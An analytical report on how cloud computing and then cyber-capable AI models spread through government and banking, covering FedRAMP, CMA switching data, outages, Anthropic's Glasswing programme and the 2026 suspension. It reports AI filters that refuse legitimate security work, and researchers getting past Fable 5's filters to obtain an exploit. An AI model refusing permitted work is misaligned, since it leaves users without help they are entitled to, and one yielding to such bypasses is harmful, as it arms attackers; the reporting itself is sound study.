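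Customers have since said something similar. Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to 'phenomenal partnership'* reports that the CIA's technology chief credited the contract with getting the agency where it is today, and that her counterpart at the National Security Agency (NSA) said his agency was building on the CIA's work. The NSA has given AWS a separate $10 billion contract. The software company Salesforce also chose AWS to reach buyers of classified systems. These witnesses are better placed than Jassy to judge, though they too were speaking at an AWS conference. The other intelligence agencies' use of the CIA's contract is weak evidence of imitation, because the contract was meant for them from the start. The NSA's later purchase is closer to imitation, but by then the NSA had years of experience with AWS.

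Capital One, an early adopter among large American banks, cited its own assessment of security rather than the CIA's example. In 2015, its chief information officer told an AWS conference that the bank had developed a security model with Amazon and believed it could operate more securely in the public cloud than in its own data centres. In 2019, an intruder got past a badly configured firewall and copied data on about 106 million of the bank's customers and applicants. The OCC, its supervisor, fined it $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before the move. Capital One still closed the last of its eight data centres in 2020, so it could no longer fall back on them. One bank's experience can't establish why the others moved.

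The government was also encouraging agencies to use the cloud before the CIA signed its contract. In 2011, the Obama administration's "Cloud First" policy required agencies to use cloud services wherever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. The administration also created FedRAMP to certify such services. Some of the agencies that moved to the cloud after 2013 would have done so even if the CIA had not.

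### Five years with GCC High

Because FedRAMP's small team couldn't keep up with demand, many agencies reviewed products themselves using FedRAMP's standards, and started using the products before FedRAMP had finished its own review. Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of its office software for sensitive government data, entered the government this way. ProPublica reconstructed what happened from internal memos, emails, minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

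The Justice Department went first. Some officials worried about who might get access to court and police records, but the department's specialists thought GCC High could meet its security needs. An outside firm hired by Microsoft assessed the product, as FedRAMP's rules required, and the department then reviewed it. In early 2020, Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. Her decision also got the product listed as "in process" on FedRAMP's public marketplace, where other agencies could see it.

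FedRAMP's own review began that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data travelled between Microsoft's servers and where the system encrypted it. They say Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams. Microsoft said this was too difficult to do for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with email, but they never got any further. According to a former reviewer, two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted that they couldn't get the information they needed either. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet.

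In 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorised, and stole emails from senior officials. That October, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft it would have to start again. The review had been slow and thin. Over three and a half years, his staff had spent 480 hours on it, less than three hours a week, and held 18 technical sessions with the company.

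By then other agencies had bought GCC High, taking the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met federal standards. Defence contractors such as Boeing had bought it too, and some feared losing their contracts if FedRAMP refused to approve it. At a meeting in December 2023, Rogers sided with Microsoft against the reviewers. Her department could not easily stop using the product, and without FedRAMP's approval she would have taken the blame for any serious breach.

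A new director restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a new team. The team reviewed two of the product's many services, found problems with basics such as fixing known flaws promptly, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It noted that refusal would affect agencies already using GCC High, and concluded that authorising the product with conditions was better value. FedRAMP granted the conditional authorisation on 26 December 2024 and attached a report that warned of unknown risks.

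Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted, and that it has met the conditions. Rogers, whom Microsoft hired in 2025, stands by her evaluation, and the company says her job is unrelated to it. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High but said it had strengthened oversight since 2020. It also said FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. But agencies often lack the staff to make that judgement.

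An agency that looked at the marketplace in mid-2020 was mostly relying on the Justice Department's opinion of GCC High. It might have thought that an outside assessor and FedRAMP also had confidence in the product, but the assessors reportedly had doubts and FedRAMP had barely started its review. ProPublica does not report a breach of GCC High itself, and the authorisation may prove harmless. But the reviewers' evidence was no better in December 2024 than when Conrad had stopped the review fourteen months earlier. The main argument for approval was the number of users, who had arrived because the rules let them adopt GCC High before FedRAMP approved it.

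### Under 1% a year

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has measured how often customers leave. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that British spending on cloud services had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020 and reached £10.5 billion in 2024. The CMA gives these ranges for shares of the market in Britain and the European Economic Area:

| Supplier | Processing, storage and networks | Tools for building and running applications |
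| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. At that rate, more than 90% would still be with their original provider after ten years.

The CMA found two main kinds of barrier. The first is the "egress fees" that providers charge when a customer moves data out, which most affect small customers and those with a lot of stored data. The second is technical. Each provider's services have different features and interfaces, staff trained on one cloud can't easily work on another, and data takes time to travel between clouds.

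For most businesses, the technical barriers to switching clouds are probably a larger obstacle than egress fees, the charges for moving data out. If a provider charges 5 cents a gigabyte, a company storing a million gigabytes would pay $50,000 to move its data. If ten engineers then needed a year to rewrite the company's applications for the new cloud, their salaries would cost many times more. In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) accordingly call the campaign against egress fees unproductive and blame the way large providers bundle their products.

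Many businesses need Microsoft's server and database software, which they can run on Microsoft's cloud or a rival's. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for this software than it charges its own cloud customers, so businesses that rely on the software have a reason to choose Microsoft's cloud too.

Satisfaction probably explains part of the low switching rate, since customers told the CMA that cloud services were good quality, innovative and in some ways better than running their own equipment. But the CMA also found that many customers who had considered switching, or using a second cloud, believed it would not be worth it. Microsoft and AWS had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, and competition would normally reduce such returns. The CMA calculated that if the lack of competition raised prices by 5%, British customers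 would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. Even so, AWS's share of the infrastructure market has fallen since 2020 while Microsoft's has grown, presumably because Microsoft won more of the new business.

The CMA's 1% covers only moves between clouds, but some companies have gone back to their own machines. The American software company 37signals had been spending $3.2 million a year on cloud services. In 2023 it bought servers for about $700,000 and moved its applications onto them, and it expects to save millions of dollars over five years. But 37signals had kept space in data centres and staff who knew how to run servers, so going back was much easier than it would be for Capital One.

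### Cheaper ways out

The CMA's investigators recommended that it consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on their cloud businesses. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, the CMA instead relied on changes that the two companies had made or promised. Departing customers now have 180 days to move their data without paying egress fees, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. The waiver also covers moving a single service. Both companies agreed to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds that a customer uses side by side, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

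Both companies promised to write the free transfers into British contracts, so a customer could sue over them. But the law firm Macfarlanes points out in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) that without the special status, the CMA has no statutory power to monitor or enforce the other promises. If they fail, the CMA would first have to carry out the investigation it put off. The CMA defends this approach by saying that it brought changes sooner and leaves formal action available, but admitted that it did not yet know how much the changes would help customers.

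At its first check in October 2026, the CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had dropped their fees for leaving and begun to connect their data centres to rivals'. It asked them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). The CMA has not ruled out a full investigation and plans another update in spring 2027. It has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, which could let it tackle the licensing prices. It must decide by 13 February 2027. Microsoft disagrees and says its products are open to others.

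Several of the British concessions copy the EU's Data Act, whose switching rules took effect in September 2025. A customer in the EU can leave a cloud provider with at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. Providers of basic processing and storage must also help a departing customer get comparable results on the new service, though the customer still has to pay its own engineers.

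The European Commission went further on 8 December 2026, designating AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers", the first cloud services covered by its rules for dominant digital platforms. Neither had met the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, as The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported when the Commission announced its preliminary view in June. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* shows that the Commission relied partly on the same evidence as the CMA, including proprietary features that make it hard for businesses to switch. The companies have six months to comply.

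### When one region fails

Just before 8 a.m. London time on 20 October 2025, two automatic processes at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia interfered with each other and erased the network address of an important database. Other AWS services that depended on the database then failed. Amazon attributed the incident to a hidden flaw in the software that manages these addresses. Full recovery took about fifteen hours. The outage disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and, across the Atlantic, Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority.

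Shared failures of this kind can be a problem even if the cloud is more reliable than what it replaced. Imagine a hundred banks with their own servers, each of which fails for 20 hours a year at random times. They all move to one cloud, which fails for 5 hours a year. Total downtime drops from 2,000 bank-hours a year to 500, and every bank is better off. Before the move, however, ten of the banks would almost never have been down at the same time. Now all hundred go down together for 5 hours a year, and customers can't use another bank instead.

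If every bank could run on either of two clouds, each down for 5 hours a year at unrelated times, both clouds would be down together for about ten seconds a year. But switching between them takes time and can fail, and each bank has to pay to build and maintain everything twice. According to the CMA, even large customers tend to concentrate their spending on one main provider.

Early users had some chance of discovering the risk of an outage like the one in October. In its 2013 complaint, IBM argued that the CIA had ignored press reports of earlier outages at Amazon. The GAO rejected this argument because the evaluators had seen the reports and thought they lacked the detail to justify marking Amazon down. However, early users could not have observed the effect of an outage once so many others depended on the same supplier. In Britain, nearly every public body now relies on American cloud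 companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk*.

### What an exit plan can do

Financial regulators have responded with rules for banks and their suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers need a documented and tested exit plan for any technology service that supports an important function. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data without disrupting its business. Firms must also consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 critical suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which they can now inspect directly.

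British banks also have to plan for leaving an important supplier, including in an emergency. Separate rules, in force since January 2025, let regulators oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical. Those suppliers must test their resilience, report serious incidents and prepare for the end of a service. But when AWS had an outage that October, the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, and the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee wrote to ask why.

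An exit plan is meant for a supplier that goes bankrupt, becomes unacceptable or raises its prices too much. It is little use in an outage like October's, which lasted fifteen hours, because moving a bank to another cloud takes months. A plan that works for one bank may also not work if all of them have to leave the same supplier at once. If AWS has 35% of the infrastructure market, and Microsoft and Google have 42.5% between them, those two would need to grow by about 80% to take in all of AWS's customers. The American carriers that had to replace Huawei's equipment at the same time had far less to move, and they still ran into shortages.

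Exit plans also affect how much power a supervisor has in practice. If a critical supplier in the EU ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. They are unlikely to do so if the banks have no workable alternative, for much the same reason that FedRAMP did not refuse GCC High.

### Was the old way safer?

Organisations that moved to the cloud were often leaving less secure systems. In March 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and broke into tens of thousands of organisations that ran it on their own servers. Microsoft's cloud version was not vulnerable. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software, and again the cloud version was not vulnerable. A cloud provider can fix a flaw once for all its customers, while organisations that run their own servers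 each have to notice the warning and install the repair. At an event in 2015, security staff at the American intelligence agencies similarly argued that one simpler system was easier to protect than many old data centres. Darrow notes that AWS sponsored the event.

Governments that own their data centres can also lose the data in them. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre took hundreds of public services offline and destroyed a storage system holding 858 terabytes of officials' files, which had no outside backup. A large cloud provider can keep copies at several sites, but customers have to choose and pay for that option.

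These cases are good evidence that many organisations run their own systems badly. They don't measure how much safer the average organisation becomes when it moves to the cloud, which also depends on the provider. The Justice Department regarded GCC High as an improvement on old government data centres. It may well have been right, but FedRAMP could not see enough of the system to confirm it.

The 2023 attack on Microsoft's cloud also shows how one breach of a shared service can expose many customers. Hackers who had obtained a single Microsoft signing key used it to forge logins and read mailboxes at 22 organisations. The State Department detected the break-in and reported it to Microsoft, but only Microsoft could cancel the key and shut the hackers out. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture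 was inadequate.

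## How did cyber-capable AI models spread from a few partners in 2026?

Cyber-capable AI models are spreading much faster than cloud computing, which took about a decade to become the default for sensitive work. In April 2026, about fifty organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. By October, anyone with a paid account, proof of identity and legitimate security work could apply to use its successor.

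### Why the same skill serves attackers

A cyber-capable model searches a program's code for mistakes that would let an outsider steal data or take control. It can test a suspected flaw by building an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it, and can then draft a repair, called a patch. Defenders need all three abilities and attackers need only the first two, so Anthropic calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

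Announcing a software flaw so that people can fix it also alerts attackers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

Finding flaws therefore helps a defender only if repairs keep up. Suppose a bank's software has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker with a similar model has a 10% chance of finding each one that is still open. If the bank finds and repairs 90, the attacker has a 65% chance of finding at least one of the other ten. If the bank finds 90 but repairs only 45, the attacker's chance rises to 99.7%, almost the same as if the bank had never looked.

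### Eight weeks with about fifty partners

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, because it had no safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses. Instead it launched a programme for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven other launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and $125 per million it writes.

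The partners' access was a pilot as defined here. It was limited, Anthropic called it a research preview, and the company promised a public report within 90 days. But Anthropic said at the launch that its eventual goal was for users to deploy such models safely at scale. It had largely decided on wide deployment, though not on the timing or safeguards.

Anthropic's 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. At an unnamed bank, the model had helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow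 down.

On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, subject to security checks. They included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) justifies the quick expansion by predicting that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

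In the same announcement, Anthropic says it wants to spur institutions "toward operating norms that reflect this reality". It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as were then in the programme. Some of the habits it recommends, such as installing patches faster, don't require its models. But Anthropic sells such tools, so it is also forecasting demand for its own products. The estimate could still be right, especially if attackers get similar models.

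As in the earlier example of fifty organisations over eight weeks, even a record with no incidents would have been compatible with a 32% chance of an incident at each organisation within a year. Anthropic's May update reported the number of flaws and patches but not accidents or misuse, so it did not show whether any incidents had occurred.

### From partners to paying customers

A week after the June expansion, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public, Claude Fable 5, with filters that block most cyber work. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners, is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On 2 June, the company had said it had yet to develop safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. Fable 5 partly avoided the need for precision. An Anthropic manager told Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*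 (2026), that its filters were deliberately conservative and might also block some legitimate security work.

Access widened again after an interruption in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models. From 21 August, business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code, as described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, and it is helping security companies build Mythos into their products in the same way. A bank that buys such a product may come to depend on Mythos without having applied for access.

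On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its separate arrangements with three tiers of access and moved existing Glasswing members to the highest. By early December the tiers included Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set these terms:

| Tier | Main use | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
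| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants have to verify their identity and describe their security work. Anthropic keeps most users' data to look for misuse, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. From 15 December, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived access keys.

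The lowest tier is much more restricted than its name suggests. Anthropic tested its safeguards on 50 cyber tasks with another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams as Glasswing Finds 129,000* (2026) reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access, and none for users with Red Team Access, for whom the model completed 34. By the rule of three, blocking all 50 is still consistent with up to 6% of such tasks getting through, and an attacker whose first request fails can rephrase it.

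On 30 November, Mythos became available on GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for American government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) says that approved customers can use it there, even with data covered by American arms-export rules. Government agencies that already use Amazon's cloud can therefore add Mythos without switching providers.

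### What outsiders can confirm

The evidence for the models' skill is strong, and some of it comes from outside Anthropic. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, patched a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser after testing the model. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before.

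The programme's effect on the security of the world's software is much less certain. In October, Anthropic said that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had added 5,500. Partners and reviewers had so far rated more than 33,000 of these as serious. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because partners that had found many flaws had more reason to answer. Outsiders can't check the total because most companies don't publish the flaws they find in their own software.

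Booz Allen, a government contractor, says that one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, a job that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Anthropic published this account, and Booz Allen sells security services, so this too is a participant's own assessment.

Outsiders can check the open-source flaws, which Anthropic lists in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, analysed the figures for 2 November, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports the results:

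| Open-source findings | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Total claimed | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those listed, duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Of those listed, real and distinct | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed 217 of the 5,083 real flaws they knew about, or only about 4%. The repairs were about 0.6% of all the findings, but that is a less fair measure because people had not yet checked most of them. The ledger gained only 15 repairs between September and November. In May, Anthropic had said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch.

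VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, given the many duplicates. VulnCheck and Anthropic may be counting duplicates differently, since a duplicate is a real flaw that somebody has already reported. If only the 419 withdrawn entries count as errors, 94.3% of the ledger is genuine, which is close to Anthropic's figure. But maintainers still have to spend time recognising duplicates.

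Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. One project isn't enough to establish the general error rate, and the reports may have been among the nearly 5,000 unverified ones that Anthropic had sent in bulk to maintainers who asked for them. Even so, the programme passes the work of checking its findings on to people who may never have used the model.

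Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. These fixes could be more important than the work it records. Companies can often repair their own code faster than volunteers can. For example, Anthropic said in May that customers of its code-scanning product had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a model that was already public. Glasswing may therefore have made commercial software considerably safer while overloading open-source projects, but the public evidence mainly covers the overload.

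### How banks got access

JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named on 7 April, but within two weeks most of its largest American rivals also had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026), in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, cite an unnamed source who said Bank of America had taken part since the start. The chief executives of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs told analysts that their banks had the model, and another source said Citigroup was testing it internally. Bank of New York Mellon confirmed its access on an earnings call, according to S&P Global (2026).

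These banks may have been following JPMorgan's decision to take part, but they could not have been copying its results, because Anthropic published the programme's first results only on 22 May. They also faced a common threat. Barclays' chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, called Mythos a serious threat to the global banking system. If a bank expects attackers to obtain such a model soon, it has a reason to test its own systems whatever its rivals do. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, described the danger as part of a trend the bank had long been dealing with.

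Competition also seems to have contributed. Some banks without access questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said that "of course everyone is trying to gain access", though he also thought it right to limit access for now. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the model. Anthropic's caution in restricting sales may have added to demand by making the model look more valuable.

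Banks elsewhere had to wait. In late April, Cyprus Mail carried a report that Anthropic planned to give European and British banks access within days or weeks. But on 8 May, a source told S&P Global that eurozone banks still had no access. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have the model so that none would be disadvantaged. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* mentions reports that the White House was blocking further expansion. The June expansion reached many more countries, but Anthropic did not name the new members.

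Some European banks without direct access to Mythos tried to benefit from it through other companies. The Dutch bank ING worked with suppliers that had the model to put protective measures in place, and the Swiss bank UBS stayed in close contact with technology partners that were testing it. When suppliers fix their software, banks that have never used the model are protected too, but someone still has to scan each bank's own programs.

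Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Mizuho and SMFG, expected access by the end of May. They learned of this in meetings with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to an unnamed source. Neither Anthropic nor the banks confirmed it at the time. If the source was right, a US official was helping to distribute a private company's product to foreign banks.

### OpenAI's rival programme

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, also restricts its strongest cyber tools to vetted users, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In an example OpenAI published in May, a user wants an exploit for a known flaw to check that a repair worked. The ordinary GPT-5.5 model could refuse and refer the user to the programme, while approved users could get help with the test. OpenAI lists the American lender US Bank among the participants. It also gave an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to American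 and British government institutes so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

By June, OpenAI had granted nine major British banks access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. FinTech Global's *OpenAI expands GPT-5.5 Cyber rollout to major UK banks* mentions Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, and adds that NatWest and Santander had access through existing agreements. Rolfe's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity AI Access to Major UK Banks* reports that selected financial firms in continental Europe, Canada and Japan were to follow. In May, a Bank of England spokesperson declined to say whether any British bank had Mythos.

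George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, presented the company as getting the technology into the right hands rather than hoarding it. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Extends Cybersecurity AI Access to UK Banks* (2026) reports that he still opposed making such tools broadly available. His argument for sharing the technology is reasonable, since a defensive tool only protects those who can use it, but it also suits OpenAI as it tries to win customers that its rival has kept waiting.

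With two suppliers, a bank that one rejects can apply to the other, and a fault in one company's model need not affect every bank. But each supplier has less to gain from being strict. If Anthropic turns away a bank that OpenAI then accepts, Anthropic loses a customer and the bank still gets a cyber-capable model. This doesn't prove that competition caused the 2026 expansions, because both companies had said they intended to widen access.

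### What officials have asked of banks

American officials went furthest in encouraging use. In April, Trump administration officials urged banks to use Mythos to look for flaws (The Star, *Wall Street banks try out Anthropic's Mythos as US urges testing*). The Treasury and the Federal Reserve also called in bank chief executives for a briefing on the risk. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws discovered by AI (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse to share and patch AI-discovered*). Experts consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but said the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

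Officials elsewhere were at first more concerned with the threat the models posed than with using them. The European Central Bank and other regulators asked banks whether they understood the danger and could respond to it, according to a banking source. South Korea's financial supervisor met security officials from financial firms. Japan set up a working group of 36 organisations, including its major banks, its central bank and the local branches of Anthropic and OpenAI, to find weaknesses and plan coordinated patching.

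British regulators were the most active in the autumn. In October, the Financial Conduct Authority warned that firms' existing controls could not keep up (Hodge (2026), in *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had warned G20 finance officials in August that advanced AI could make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to repeat on a large scale (Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026)).

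On 19 November, UK regulators proposed guidance to help financial firms prepare for cyberattacks and recover from them (Investment Week, *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise*, 2026). Under the proposals, boards should take responsibility for cyber risk (Shepherd, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, 2026). The regulators separately published non-binding practices for responding as AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026). The Bank of England will also include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of whether financial firms can keep operating through a severe disruption (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026).

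*Frontier AI*, an article from the Bank of England's information-sharing forum, explains how to design a "harness", the software that surrounds a model and controls what it can do, so that firms can use advanced AI for defence.

On the ladder from silence to requirement, these acts rank as follows:

| Official act | What it concerns | Nearest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American officials urge banks to test Mythos | Using a model | Informal guidance |
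| European and South Korean supervisors question banks | Preparing for the threat | Silence on use |
| Japan forms a working group | Finding weaknesses and planning repairs | Guidance at most |
| White House launches Gold Eagle | Sharing and repairing flaws | Silence on use |
| Bank of England's forum publishes its harness article | Using a model under control | Guidance |
| British regulators publish practices and proposals | Preparing for attacks and recovering from them | Guidance |
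| Bank of England plans its 2027 test | Staying in operation during an attack | Supervisory expectation, but of resilience |

None of these actions requires banks to use a cyber-capable model, and none clearly establishes that supervisors expect them to. The American, eurozone and Japanese actions date from April to July, and supervisors there may have gone further since. Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government check who will use the model, not whether it is safe to use, so they don't amount to certification.

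A supervisor that requires only resilience can still end up expecting banks to use AI models. Suppose it takes no position on AI but expects banks to find and repair newly announced software flaws within three days. One bank meets the deadline with a model, and another meets it by hiring twenty more specialists. If the second bank later misses a deadline, inspectors will probably ask why it did not use a model.

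## Is the use of cyber-capable models already hard to reverse?

Most organisations could probably still give up cyber-capable models without much expense or delay. How safe that would be depends on what tools attackers have, a problem that banks using credit derivatives and police forces using cameras never faced. In June 2026, the US government accidentally created a short test of going without the newest models.

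### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive did not affect its other models and gave no details of the government's concern.

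Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

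Customers therefore lost the two newest models but kept many others. Some Glasswing partners also kept Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. Techzine reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, confirmed it still had access. So at least some of the organisations with the most experience of such models never had to work without one. Anthropic's account includes no figures on what customers used instead or whether anyone's work stopped.

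Security experts soon pressed for the models' return. Two days after the order, an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had more than 40 signatures (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). SC Media later counted 126, including at least 21 chief executives and 26 current or former heads of security. The signatories wanted defenders to have the best tools, but described models like Mythos as "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, objected that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. The signatories' two claims are compatible if the Amazon technique unlocked only routine work and the full model could do much more, as Anthropic maintained. In that case, most of what the public lost with Fable 5 was available elsewhere, because its filters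 blocked the advanced work.

On 26 June, the government allowed more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Foreign partners had to wait longer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5. However, the government lifted the controls on both models four days later, and they returned on 1 July.

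*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a return to the earlier status quo, but the government did gain something. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses harmless requests more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models so they could test them before release. Collingridge would have expected control to be this easy so early in a technology's life.

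The episode is weak evidence about entrenchment, because nobody can come to depend on a model in three days. It does show that a supplier can switch off a cyber-capable model within hours. The models' quick return doesn't prove that the country needed them, since the government had also obtained changes it wanted.

### What defenders depend on

By June, Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release, according to Anthropic. A single scan creates almost no dependence, because a repaired flaw stays repaired when the model is gone. Checks before every release are harder to give up, because without the model a company has to delay its releases, hire more reviewers or accept more flaws. Anthropic also suggests using such models to rebuild old programs in safer programming languages. If a company's engineers never learn the rebuilt code, they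 may need a model to maintain it. Anthropic doesn't give numbers for any of these uses, so it's unclear how many partners would struggle to stop using the model.

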